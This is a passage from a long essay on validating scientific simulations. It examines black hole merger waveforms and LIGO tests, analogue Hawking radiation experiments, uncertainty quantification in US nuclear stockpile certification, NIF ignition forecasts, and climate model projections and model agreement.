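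Energy and angular momentum must balance as well. Baker, Campanelli and colleagues report in *Comparisons of binary black hole merger waveforms* that the waves in the Brownsville simulation carried off 3.5 per cent of the mass and 27 per cent of the angular momentum. The final hole had 3.5 per cent less mass and 26.9 per cent less angular momentum than the system began with. The programmers calculated the two sets of figures from different parts of the grid, so an error in the waves alone would have made them disagree.

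The approximations also provided a check where they overlapped with the simulations. The Brownsville group took its starting orbit from the post-Newtonian approximation and the Goddard group from earlier numerical work, and the two orbits differed by less than 1 per cent. Pretorius calculated the final hole's spin in two ways, one of which used a formula valid only for Kerr holes. The results agreed closely, even shortly after the merger, when he might have expected the hole to be too distorted for either method.

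When the three groups compared their programs, the Brownsville and Goddard waveforms differed by less than 3 per cent at the peak. Pretorius's had a slightly higher frequency, probably because his black holes were spinning a little in the run used for the comparison, though Baker and colleagues wanted further runs to confirm this. Lovelace and colleagues later made a stricter comparison between two programs that shared no subroutines and used different forms of Einstein's equations. *Numerical Relativity of Compact Binaries in the 21st Century* (2018) reports that the main parts of their waveforms agreed to better than 99.9 per cent. The teams began comparing results only after their first runs had finished, and they made no special effort to make the programs agree. This matters because programmers who know the expected answer may stop looking for mistakes once they get it.

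The two programs still differed by more than the teams' estimates of their numerical errors. Slightly different starting conditions may account for some of the gap, but a team that relied on convergence alone would have been somewhat overconfident.

These checks are about as good as verification gets, but they test only whether the programs solve Einstein's equations correctly. The programs would have agreed just as well if those equations were wrong for strong gravity.

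### The first detection

On 14 September 2015, the two detectors of LIGO, an American observatory that uses lasers to measure minute stretching of space, recorded a wave that physicists named GW150914. Over 0.2 seconds, its frequency rose from 35 to 150 cycles per second and its strength reached its peak. Two black holes, about 36 and 29 times the Sun's mass, had produced the wave when they merged about 1.3 billion years ago.

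Abbott and colleagues, the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, looked for the waveform from general relativity that best fitted the signal. Each simulation takes a week or more, which is too slow for searching a huge number of possible masses and spins, so they used faster formulas fitted to simulations. They checked the formulas by adding simulated waves to real detector noise and analysing the result as if it were a real signal. They then subtracted the best-fitting waveform from the data, which should have left only noise if general relativity was right.

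To find out, they used an algorithm that can fit a wave of almost any shape, provided that it appears in both detectors. They ran it on what was left and on 100 four-second stretches of ordinary noise from around the same time, and could not tell the difference. The leftover wave, if there was one, had a signal-to-noise ratio R of at most 7.3, at 95 per cent confidence. The signal's own ratio S was 25.3. The match between the predicted wave and the true one was therefore at least

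S / √(S² + R²) = 25.3 / √(25.3² + 7.3²) ≈ 0.96

Abbott and colleagues conclude that the signal verified general relativity's prediction to better than 4 per cent. That figure measures how closely two waves correlate, not the size of the difference between them, so the test is less strict than it sounds. A leftover wave at the limit would have had more than a quarter of the strength of the fitted one. *Tests of General Relativity with the Binary Black Hole Signals* (2019), a reanalysis, lowered the limit on the leftover wave to 6.1 and raised the match to 0.97, but at a less demanding confidence level of 90 per cent.

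Abbott and colleagues also divided the signal at 132 cycles per second, just before the merger. They used the lower frequencies to estimate the masses and spins of the two original holes, and from these the mass and spin of the final hole. They then estimated the final hole's mass and spin from the higher frequencies alone, and the two estimates agreed within their errors. General relativity could have failed this test. When the researchers applied it to artificial signals in which the holes lost energy at a rate that violated general relativity, the test could detect the violation even when it would have been too small to notice in the pulsars.

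### Stronger tests in 2025 and 2026

The loudest signal so far, GW250114, arrived on 14 January 2025. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 76, about three times that of GW150914, which came from a similar pair of black holes. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, 2025) reports, with 90 per cent confidence, that the leftover wave has a signal-to-noise ratio of at most 6.86. By the formula above, the match is at least 0.996, and the leftover has at most about 9 per cent of the signal's strength.

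They could also examine the ringdown in detail. The frequency of its main tone was within a few per cent of the prediction, and the time it took to fade was within roughly 10 per cent. They found a second tone that faded faster, and the strengths of the two tones agreed with a simulation of a similar merger. The data also supported Stephen Hawking's theorem that the total surface area of black holes cannot decrease in a merger, with a significance of 4.8 standard deviations.

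In July 2026 the collaborations' *GWTC-5.0* (2026) raised the number of signals used for such tests to 168. The leftovers were consistent with noise for every signal analysed. Two of the 72 signals from the latest observing period had leftovers so strong that noise would produce them only 3 per cent of the time, but we should expect about two such cases among 72 signals by chance.

One result agrees less well with general relativity. When the collaborations combined the ringdowns of many signals in *GWTC-4.0* (2026), the theory's prediction lay at the edge of the region containing 98.6 per cent of the probability, although the uncertainty on that figure ran from 89 to 100 per cent. The agreement improved after they added newer signals, especially GW250114, but the prediction is still in the tails of the combined result. They suggest that there may be too few signals. Earlier they had also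 listed unusual noise, unrealistic assumptions about the black holes and bias in the selection of signals as possible explanations. A departure from the theory common to all black holes should be clearest in the loudest signal, GW250114, but that signal on its own agrees well with the theory, so one of these explanations seems more likely than new physics.

*GWTC-5.0* also dropped the test that divides each signal in two, because other researchers had found that it can report a discrepancy in some ordinary signals. This problem mainly casts doubt on the disagreements the test finds. But a bias could in principle also cancel a real discrepancy, so the agreement for GW150914 is slightly weaker evidence than it was in 2016.

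### How far the tests depend on the theory

LIGO's main searches compare the data with a large set of waveforms calculated from general relativity, and physicists then use the same theory to infer what kind of black holes produced the signal. An obvious worry is that the results fit general relativity only because both steps assume it.

Pretorius's 2005 simulation gave the final black hole a spin of 0.70, close to the published value of 0.67 for GW150914. This agreement is hardly evidence that the simulation was accurate, because the published value was not measured directly. Abbott and colleagues estimated the original black holes' masses and spins by fitting waveforms from general relativity to the signal, then converted them into a final spin with formulas taken from simulations.

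The ringdown provides a fairer comparison, because the theory helped determine the prediction but not the frequency the detectors recorded. From the inferred mass and spin, the theory predicts a tone of about 251 cycles per second that fades with a time constant of 4 milliseconds. Abbott and colleagues fitted a fading tone to the end of the signal without fixing its frequency or fading time in advance. From about 3 milliseconds after the merger, the fit was consistent with the prediction.

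More seriously, the fit may hide an error. In the earlier simple machine example, the engineer's estimate of the conversion rate partly compensated for the missing friction. Similarly, if general relativity were slightly wrong, the best-fitting waveform might have the wrong masses and spins and still leave little behind when subtracted from the data. Abbott and colleagues say their 4 per cent limit covers only effects that a change in the masses and spins could not imitate. Comparing the two parts of a signal helps, because an error would escape notice only if it distorted both estimates in the same way.

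The searches could also miss a merger whose signal looked nothing like the templates. Searches for bursts of any shape could catch such a merger if the signal were strong, and the artificial violations of general relativity that Abbott and colleagues tried were too subtle to hide a signal from the ordinary search. So there is good evidence that general relativity describes the mergers LIGO has found, but weaker evidence that it describes every merger.

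### Hawking radiation

Hawking's other famous prediction has had no such test. In 1974 he combined general relativity with quantum theory and concluded that a black hole should glow like a warm body and slowly lose mass. The temperature is

T = ħc³ / (8πGMk)

where M is the hole's mass and the other symbols are constants of nature. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun it is about 0.00000006 degrees above absolute zero. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is at 2.7 degrees and drowns it out. *Black holes ain't so black* (2019), an introduction to Hawking's work, reports that astronomers have never seen the radiation and could not detect it from any black hole they know of.

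Theory gives less support to the prediction of radiation than to simulations of mergers. If we follow the radiation back in time towards the edge of the hole, its wavelength shrinks without limit. It soon becomes far shorter than anything physicists have studied, and reaches the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where they expect both theories to need replacing. Hawking's calculation assumes that the familiar equations still hold there, or that their failure doesn't affect the result. The need for this assumption is called the *trans-Planckian problem*.

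In 1981 William Unruh proposed a way round this problem using the dumb holes mentioned earlier, in which a fluid flows too fast for sound to escape. He showed that the equation for sound in such a flow has the same form as the equation for a wave near a black hole, so by Hawking's reasoning the fluid should give off a faint hiss. The equation for sound also fails at short distances, when the wavelength is close to the spacing between the fluid's atoms. But physicists understand atoms, and they can test by experiment whether the fluid still gives off the hiss.

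Jeff Steinhauer reported in 2016 that a sonic black hole emits the sound equivalent of Hawking radiation. He used a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum wave, and made part of it flow faster than sound. Hawking's theory predicts that sound is emitted in pairs, in which one partner escapes and the flow carries the other away. Steinhauer measured the gas's density over many repetitions and found that ripples on either side of the boundary between the slower and faster flow were correlated. He also reported that the partners were entangled, a quantum connection that ordinary noise cannot produce. The temperature of the radiation was about what the theory predicts.

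In *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, Thébault (2016) thinks we can reasonably regard this as the first conclusive observation of the quantum effect in a fluid. *Black holes ain't so black* says the observation is inconclusive until other groups confirm it.

### What a fluid can tell us about a black hole

In 2017 Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued that such experiments, if sound, can also confirm the radiation from real black holes. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) sets out their reasoning. An ordinary analogy shows only that two things are alike in some ways and so may be alike in others. Dardashti and his colleagues think this case is stronger because the models of the two systems have the same mathematical structure, and theoretical arguments suggest that the radiation does not depend on what happens at very short distances. They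 call this independence *universality*. If it holds, the difference between atoms and whatever makes up space does not affect the radiation, and a fluid can stand in for a black hole. They accept that the experiment confirms nothing about black holes without independent evidence for universality.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) reply in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that this begs the question. To apply the result to black holes, we must assume that the model adequately describes them, including near the edge, which is what we doubt when we doubt that they radiate. The experimenters can check the model against their fluid, but not against a black hole.

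We can illustrate where the two sides differ with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that universality holds for fluids and black holes alike. If it does, each kind of system has a 95 per cent chance of radiating, and if it doesn't, each has a 50 per cent chance. Before any experiment, the probability that black holes radiate is 72.5 per cent. When a fluid radiates, the probability of universality rises to about 66 per cent, and the probability that black holes radiate to about 79 per cent. This reasoning isn't circular, because it assumes only that universality might be true. If the fluid had not radiated, the probability for black holes would have dropped to about 54 per cent.

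The example also shows what worries Crowther and her colleagues. The experiment is evidence about black holes only because we treated universality as a single hypothesis that is true of both systems or of neither. If we instead use separate hypotheses for fluids and black holes, and treat them as independent, the fluid result leaves the probability for black holes at 72.5 per cent, and testing a hundred more fluids would not change it. We need reasons for linking the two, and no experiment on fluids can supply them.

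Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) partly concede the point in a more careful analysis of the same kind, *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*. They find that experiments on different kinds of fluid can increase the support, but the support levels off and never becomes conclusive, however many fluids physicists try. In the example above, it can never exceed 95 per cent.

So Crowther and her colleagues seem to be wrong that the argument has to be circular, but right about its weakness. The theoretical case for universality consists mostly of calculations in which physicists change how waves behave at short wavelengths and find that the radiation still appears. These calculations assume that the waves travel through smooth space and time. A fluid experiment is good evidence that the calculations work for a real substance. But if space stops being smooth near the Planck length,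 a black hole may differ from every fluid in a way the calculations leave out.

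## Nuclear weapons maintained without test explosions

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in a test on 23 September 1992, but its government still has to judge every year whether its weapons would work. Physicists can't simulate a nuclear explosion from established laws alone, as they can a merger of black holes, because their programs need closure assumptions for processes that nobody understands in enough detail, and because the weapons' materials age.

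The modellers have records of real explosions. The United States has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests since 1945, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* (2026), an account of US Senate testimony by the Russian news agency TASS. But nobody has observed the explosion of a weapon in its present condition, after decades of storage and repairs.

### The yearly assessment

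When the moratorium on testing began in 1992, the Department of Energy started to develop other ways of assessing the weapons. The National Research Council describes how the department's laboratories combine simulations, measurements from the old test explosions, and new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The old tests provide evidence about complete weapons, but not about how those types of weapon have changed since. Laboratory experiments can show how today's materials behave, though each usually covers only one component or process. The modellers adjust the simulation until it matches selected old tests, and can then use it to estimate how a weapon with aged or replaced parts would behave.

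Each year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) write to the Secretary of Energy about whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether they think the country needs to resume testing. In May 2026 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told the Senate that the laboratories' leaders had again certified the weapons and that there was no technical need for test explosions. President Trump had ordered a resumption of nuclear testing in October 2025, but officials had not decided by March 2026 how to carry out the order, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026).

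This kind of evidence may weaken with time. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the weapons, argued in 2007 that repeated refurbishment adds small changes that move each weapon further from the design that was tested. With each refurbishment, the simulation has to extrapolate further.

### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 the laboratories began using a common framework called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU). GAO, the office that audits government agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that NNSA had endorsed QMU as its principal method of certification. Engineers identify the critical steps in the weapon's operation, which they call performance gates. At each gate, some quantity has to stay on the right side of a threshold.

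Suppose the quantity must exceed a threshold. If V is its expected value and T is the best estimate of the threshold, the *margin* is M = V − T. The *uncertainty* is U = U₁ + U₂, where U₁ is how far the true value might fall below V, and U₂ is how far the true threshold might lie above T. If M is greater than U, the quantity clears the threshold even in the worst case the engineers have allowed for, so they want M/U to be well above 1.

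The National Research Council illustrates this with an electrical component that needs about 100 volts to work. In tests, the voltage needed varied by no more than 5 volts. The power supply delivers 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin (M) is 50 volts and the uncertainty (U) is 15 volts, so M/U is about 3.3.

Suppose the engineers tested the power supply only at room temperature, and that it loses up to 40 volts in the cold. A cold supply might deliver only 150 − 10 − 40 = 100 volts to a component that needs 105. The table shows how the ratio depends on what the engineers count as uncertainty and how they add it up.

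| How the engineers calculate U | U (volts) | M/U |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two known variations | 15 | 3.3 |
| Treat them as independent random errors: √(10² + 5²) | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Add the two known variations and the loss in the cold | 55 | 0.9 |

Nobody could tell from the ratio of 3.3 alone that the engineers had left something out. A large margin gives some protection, because an omitted error of less than 35 volts (M − U) would have done no harm. This is one good reason to want a ratio well above 1, but deciding how far above 1 is enough requires some idea of how large the omitted errors might be.

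The ratio is more useful for tracking a single weapon over time. If the supply lost 2 volts a year, the margin would shrink to 15 volts after 17.5 years, and the engineers would know to replace the part well before then. If they had omitted an error that stayed constant, they would still replace the part too late.

### What the National Academies accepted and criticised

The government wanted to build a new warhead, based on tested designs but not identical to any of them, and to certify it without a test explosion. Congress therefore asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the QMU framework. The main chapter of the council's 2008 review, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, calls the framework "sound and valuable". The committee thought it made the laboratories pay more attention to uncertainty and helped them decide which research to fund, and recommended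 that they use it more.

The committee mainly criticized how the laboratories estimated U. The laboratories mostly varied the inputs of their simulations and recorded how much the outputs changed, which covers parameter uncertainty but misses most structural uncertainty. The programs represented some physical processes crudely and omitted others, and even the largest computers could not run the best models on a grid fine enough for the answers to converge. The laboratories did not estimate the resulting numerical errors. The committee also noticed that the sensitivity studies relied on an unstated assumption that an imperfect program is still good at calculating how much each input matters.

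Four adjustable parameters, known as knobs, stood in for processes that the laboratories did not understand in detail. The committee considered these the largest gap in the science. Modellers set the knobs to match old tests, so the settings can also compensate for errors unrelated to the missing physics, such as those from a coarse grid. The fitted conversion rate in the simple machine compensated for friction in the same way. The committee warned that the laboratories could attribute a mismatch to the wrong cause and waste effort correcting it.

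The committee also wanted the laboratories to separate random variation between devices from lack of knowledge about all of them. A single value of U can hide this difference, which matters to anyone who relies on a spare. If one device in ten fails at random, using two raises the chance that at least one works from 90 to 99 per cent, but a second device doesn't help if the doubt is about a material that both contain. The committee suggested reporting a *probability of frequency*, which is the probability that a given share of the devices will work.

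The laboratories had not agreed on whether U should mean one standard deviation or two, a choice that can double or halve the ratio. According to the National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, they had also not finished identifying the performance gates, and in the 2007 assessment they explicitly applied the method to only one performance measure for each warhead type.

Checking each gate separately can also miss that a weapon that barely passes one gate may have a smaller margin at the next. The laboratories often simulated successive stages of a weapon's operation in separate calculations, so variations in the first stage did not carry over into the second unless a designer added them. The committee thought it better to sample the uncertain inputs and simulate the whole system with each sample.

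On the proposed warhead, the National Research Council concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without a test if it was "close" enough to designs they had already tested. But nobody had a way to measure closeness, and the committee asked the laboratories to look for one. It said that only a comparison with experiment can quantify a model's error, and that it is unclear how to extend such an estimate to an experiment nobody has done. The laboratories would have to rely on the judgement of experienced designers, and the committee expected the number of these designers to fall without a continuing effort to train and keep them.

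### The ignition campaign of 2009–2012

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in Livermore, California, provided a public test of similar simulation programs. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outer layer of a fuel capsule inside the cylinder, and the recoil crushes the fuel, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse. The goal was *ignition*, which here means fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers.

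The laws governing fluids, radiation and nuclear reactions were not in doubt, but the conditions were new. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) lists the energy of Nova, Livermore's previous large laser, as 120 kilojoules. NIF was designed to deliver about 15 times as much. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) reports an early forecast that ignition would take about 1 megajoule, roughly enough to bring three litres of cold water to the boil. By the time of the campaign, theory and computer models predicted ignition at 1.8 megajoules, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*

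GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) reported that independent experts thought the first attempt at ignition, planned for late that year, was unlikely to succeed. The three-year campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition. The best shots produced between a tenth and a third of the neutrons needed, and the fuel reached only half the required compression. Steven Koonin, who had reviewed the campaign for the Department of Energy, told Physics Today (*NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go*) that the best results reached only 20 per cent of the predicted yields, even after modellers had made ad hoc adjustments to their simulations.

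In 2012 a Department of Energy review attributed the failure to targets that did not behave as the programs had predicted, and found no systematic problem with the laser facility. Less of the laser's energy reached the capsule than expected, and the capsule's outer layer came off differently, so the capsule collapsed too slowly. Some of its material also mixed into the fuel. The laser had passed its tests, and experiments on separate stages of the implosion had produced excellent measurements, but no test of the laser could show how the capsule would respond to it.

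Later simulations show why testing the parts separately was not enough. Kustowski and colleagues reproduce a 2016 study in which Clark and colleagues simulated a shot fired in March 2012. Clark's team started with a perfectly smooth capsule under perfectly even X-rays, then added the known flaws one at a time and finally all together.

| Flaws in the simulation | Neutrons produced (quadrillions) | Reduction from the ideal |
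|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – |
| Rough capsule surface | about 6.6 | 5 times |
| Uneven X-rays | 3.9 | 8 times |
| Thin film that holds the capsule in place | 2.2 | 15 times |
| All flaws, in two dimensions | 1.1 | 30 times |
| All flaws, in three dimensions | 0.60 | 50 times |
| *Measured in the experiment* | *0.42* | *about 80 times* |

If the flaws had acted independently, the three separate reductions would have multiplied to a factor of 600, but the combined two-dimensional simulation gave a factor of only 30. Even with perfect knowledge of each flaw on its own, nobody could therefore have predicted their combined effect. The result also depended on the number of dimensions simulated, which is a modelling choice and not part of the physical laws. Modellers often simulate in two dimensions to save computing time, and here that nearly doubled the predicted yield.

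When the simulation included all the flaws in three dimensions, it came within about 45 per cent of the measurement. This suggests that the main problem was incomplete descriptions of real targets and simplified calculations, rather than a mistake in the established physics. But the team published this result four years after the shot, when it knew what had to be explained. Clark and colleagues also simulated a shot from September 2013 that used a different laser pulse. This time the uneven X-rays reduced the yield 20-fold, while the film reduced it only fivefold. The main cause of lost yield can therefore change with the design, so even a correct diagnosis of one design could mislead people about the next.

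### Does the failure cast doubt on the weapons?

The Energy Department runs NIF partly to support the weapons programme, so its failure to achieve ignition raised the question of whether the weapon simulations were also inaccurate. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* quotes Deeney, an NNSA official, who admitted that accurate fusion simulations would have led to ignition. He saw no cause for concern about the weapons, because the laboratories could check the weapon simulations against many past nuclear tests.

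This is a reasonable defence of the existing weapons, as long as they remain close to the versions that the government tested. But it supports using the programs only to work out the effects of small changes to something that has already worked. The ignition campaign used programs built on sound physics to predict something that had never worked in a laboratory, and the predictions were badly wrong. An untested warhead design would fall somewhere between these two cases, which is why the committee's missing measure of closeness matters so much.

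### The forecast of December 2022

After the campaign, the forecasts went from too optimistic to mostly too pessimistic. According to the American Institute of Physics, NNSA wrote in 2016 that the question was whether NIF could reach ignition in its current configuration, not when. In July 2022, *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* put current estimates of the energy needed at 5 to 10 megajoules, depending on the model. On 5 December that year, NIF ignited its fuel with 2.05 megajoules, and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules.

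One group at Livermore came closer. It started from a shot in August 2021 that had released 1.35 megajoules, just short of ignition. Livermore had repeated that shot with the same design and found that small differences in the capsules and the laser strongly affected the yield. The group therefore had results from several experiments close to the one it wanted to predict, which the modellers of 2009 had lacked.

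For each shot, Kustowski and colleagues looked for the hidden flaws, such as uneven X-rays or mixing, that would make the simulation reproduce the measurements. This requires about a million trial calculations, far too many for the full simulation, so they ran it about 30,000 times and trained a neural network to imitate it. They then estimated how the flaws varied from shot to shot.

The new design used about 8 per cent more laser energy and a slightly thicker capsule. The group ran a few dozen simulations of it, adjusted the neural network to match, and fed in the flaws inferred from the earlier shots. They took the probability of ignition to be the share of outcomes with more energy out than in. They made the correction inside the simulation, to the capsule's flaws, instead of adding a model discrepancy to the predicted yield, so that the physics could determine how the same flaws would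 affect a different capsule. Oliver and colleagues made the same choice with the spring and damper.

A few days before the shot, the group told Livermore's leaders that the chance of ignition was 50.2 per cent, according to the laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. The same method gave the 2021 design 17.3 per cent. The slides by Kustowski and colleagues instead give 48 per cent for the new design and 7 per cent for the 2021 design. Spears and colleagues published the work in *Science* in 2025. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that their model gave ignition a 74 per cent chance, and that later changes to the model's physics raised the figure from about 50 to about 70 per cent.

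Only the figure of about 50 per cent was a forecast. The changes that produced the higher figure may well have improved the model, but a team that revises its model after seeing a result can't use that result as an independent test of the revision.

A single success is weak evidence. It favours a model that gave ignition a 50 per cent chance over one that gave it 17 per cent by only about three to one, and it would have given even more support to an overconfident model that put the chance at 100 per cent. The measured yield is somewhat more informative, since it fell inside the middle half of the predicted range, near the top. Kelli Humbird, a member of the group, said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same design also agreed with the predictions.

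The group then forecast the results of three designs that nobody had fired, and gave them probabilities of ignition between 74 and 93 per cent. These forecasts rest on the assumption that new targets will have much the same flaws as the old ones. That is reasonable for a small change of design, but the most damaging flaw changed between March 2012 and September 2013. If a new design introduced a flaw that had never mattered before, the earlier shots would provide little information about it, and the forecast could be wrong despite its high stated probability.

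## Climate projections beyond the warming observed so far

Climate models, like the programs that simulate weapons and fusion, combine established laws with closure assumptions. Climate scientists have published forecasts since 1970, and the planet has warmed enough since then to test the early ones. But the projections that matter most for policy are for carbon dioxide levels and temperatures higher than anyone has measured.

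### What the established physics supplies

Lloyd (2015) explains in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* that the basic equations of a global climate model come from classical mechanics, thermodynamics and fluid dynamics. Other equations describe how the air absorbs and emits radiation. The evidence that carbon dioxide warms air goes back to John Tyndall's laboratory experiments in the mid-19th century.

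This part of the physics alone gives a rough estimate of the warming. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air reduces the heat that escapes to space by about 3.7 watts per square metre. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like an object at about −18 °C. By the standard law of thermal radiation, such an object emits about 3.8 watts per square metre more for each degree it warms. So if nothing else changed, about one degree of warming would restore the balance.

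Warming causes other changes that affect temperature. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, melting ice exposes darker ground, and clouds change. If each degree of warming causes changes that add a further f degrees, an initial degree of warming grows to 1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f) degrees. This is 2.5 degrees if f is 0.6, 3.3 degrees if it is 0.7, and 5 degrees if it is 0.8. The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide is called the *climate sensitivity*. When these feedbacks are strong, a small error in f can change the estimated sensitivity a great deal.

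Clouds are a large part of the uncertainty about f. Grid cells are typically 100 to 300 kilometres across, according to Lloyd, so cloud formation, convection and ocean mixing all need closure assumptions, which climate scientists call parameterisations. Modellers can't leave them out, because a model without its cloud rules would break down. The established physics therefore supports the claim that more carbon dioxide warms the planet much more strongly than it supports any particular figure for the warming.

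### Old projections and later warming

Modellers often check a climate model by simulating past decades, but they may have tuned its closure assumptions to the same decades. Old projections provide a fairer test. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) collects projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Its main analysis covers 17 of them. It leaves out the 2007 projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, because ten years of later data were too few to judge it.

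Each projection was compared with the temperatures measured from its publication until 2017, or until its final year if that was earlier. A projection passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between projected and measured warming included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed, four predicted too much warming and three predicted too little.

A projection can fail this test even if the model's physics is right, because it also depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, which climate scientists have no special ability to predict. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also judged the physics separately. They did not rerun the old models with the correct inputs. Instead they divided each projection's warming, ΔT, by its *forcing*, ΔF, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to human activity. They did the same for the real world, and expressed both results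 as the warming implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this second test.

The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen's group at NASA published in 1988, which featured in testimony to the US Congress that year. Its middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. A little over half of that error arose because the scenario's forcing grew 27 per cent too fast. For a given forcing, the model produced about 21 per cent too much warming (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

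The study also gave each projection a skill score on each test. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score below 0 means a forecast of no change would have done better. The table shows some of the median scores, several of which are very uncertain.

| Projection | Warming over time | Warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell (1970) | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe (1970) | 0.84 | 0.51 |
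| Hansen's group (1988), high scenario | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen's group (1988), middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC (1990) | 0.63 | 0.86 |

On the first test, Mitchell's projection looks like one of the best and Hansen's high scenario like one of the worst, but the second test reverses their order. Several models from the 1970s ignored the delay in warming that occurs because the oceans absorb heat, so they produced too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small and partly cancelled the first error.

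RealClimate (2019), a website written by climate scientists, said the study should increase confidence that current models are "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". The scores support this better for the later models in the table than for the 1970 models. The average score across all 17 projections was 0.69 on both tests, so judging the physics separately did not raise the average. The number of passes rose from ten on the first test to 14 on the second, probably in part because uncertainty about the real forcing makes the second test easier to pass.

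The 17 projections are also not 17 independent tests, because they all concern the same episode of warming and three come from Hansen's 1988 model. Still, the success of the early models is hard to dismiss. When they appeared, scientists thought the world had been cooling for some decades, so a forecast that extended the recent trend would have got the direction wrong.

Anyone judging a forecast that depends on human choices also needs to separate errors in the model from errors in its inputs. Otherwise, they can reject a good model because of a bad guess about policy, or trust a bad model because of a lucky one. But forecasters could abuse this separation by blaming every failure on the inputs. Adjusting for the inputs is fair only if forecasters stated them in advance and other people can measure their actual values. It also works best when the inputs don't depend on the outcome. Backtests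 of AI forecasts may not meet this condition, since investment in computing depends partly on how well AI performs.

### When models agree

Records of past warming cannot directly test a projection for a much hotter world, so scientists often check whether different models agree. Lloyd cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles relying on agreement between models as a source of confidence.

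Models can agree with one another and still be wrong, as two sets of simulations that she describes illustrate. In the first, 14 models that included greenhouse gases simulated the 20th century 58 times, and their average matched the observed warming of about 0.8 degrees. In the second, five models that included only natural influences, such as volcanoes, simulated it 19 times. These models also agreed with one another, but they produced too little warming late in the century.

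Lloyd's case for agreement therefore requires more than matching outputs. The models in the first set share a "causal core", the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat, and laboratory experiments independently support this core. The models differ in their rules for clouds and ocean mixing, and each rule has some evidence of its own. The models also reproduce the pattern of warming across the globe and at different heights, a pattern that would look different if the Sun had caused the warming. She argues that if the result stays correct while everything around the core varies, we have better reason to think the core produces it.

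This is a good argument that greenhouse gases caused much of the recent warming, which is what Lloyd wants to explain. It is less useful for predicting the size of future warming, because models can agree about the past for different reasons. Polluting particles cool the planet by blocking sunlight, but nobody knows exactly how much. Suppose one model has an implied warming of 1.5 degrees per doubling of carbon dioxide and a past forcing of 2.4 watts per square metre. Another has an implied warming of 2.25 degrees and a past forcing of 1.6 watts, because it assumes that pollution cancelled more of the greenhouse effect. Both give 0.97 degrees of past warming. If the pollution later clears and the forcing reaches 5 watts in both models, the first gives 2.0 degrees of warming and the second gives 3.0.

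In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asks whether agreement among models about the future shows that a prediction is probably true, that scientists should be significantly more confident in it, or that their evidence for it is more secure. She concludes that the arguments she considers do not justify any of these inferences for the climate models of the time.

When climate models agree on a prediction, we can infer that it is probably true only if we have a reason to think that at least one of them is probably accurate enough on that question. To become much more confident in the prediction, we need a reason to think the models would probably have disagreed if it were false. Agreement can also make the evidence more secure, so that the conclusion would survive the discovery that some assumption is wrong, but only if the models cover the plausible alternatives. *Robustness of Climate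 Models* restates this argument and identifies error common to all the models as the main worry.

Such errors are likely because the models are related. Modelling groups borrow code from one another, and new versions inherit much of the old ones. Lloyd herself accepts that many models are variants of others, and so can't count as separate measurements of the same quantity. A formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. If n models have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

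n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.9, and no number of further models could raise it above 2. The value of 0.5 is invented, and nobody can measure the correlation of errors in predictions of a climate that has not occurred yet.

Components shared between climate models are a problem only where they may be wrong. Little is lost if every model uses the same well-tested equations for radiation, but if most use similar rules for clouds, their agreement about clouds may reflect one team's guess. Lloyd and Parker therefore disagree less than they seem to, since Lloyd's argument concerns a well-tested cause of past warming and Parker's concerns predictions that also depend on the uncertain rules. Dethier describes the apparent consensus among philosophers as close to Parker's view, but adds that the problem is with using agreement as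 evidence rather than with the models, so other ways of using them should be more informative.

### Looking for evidence in the distant past

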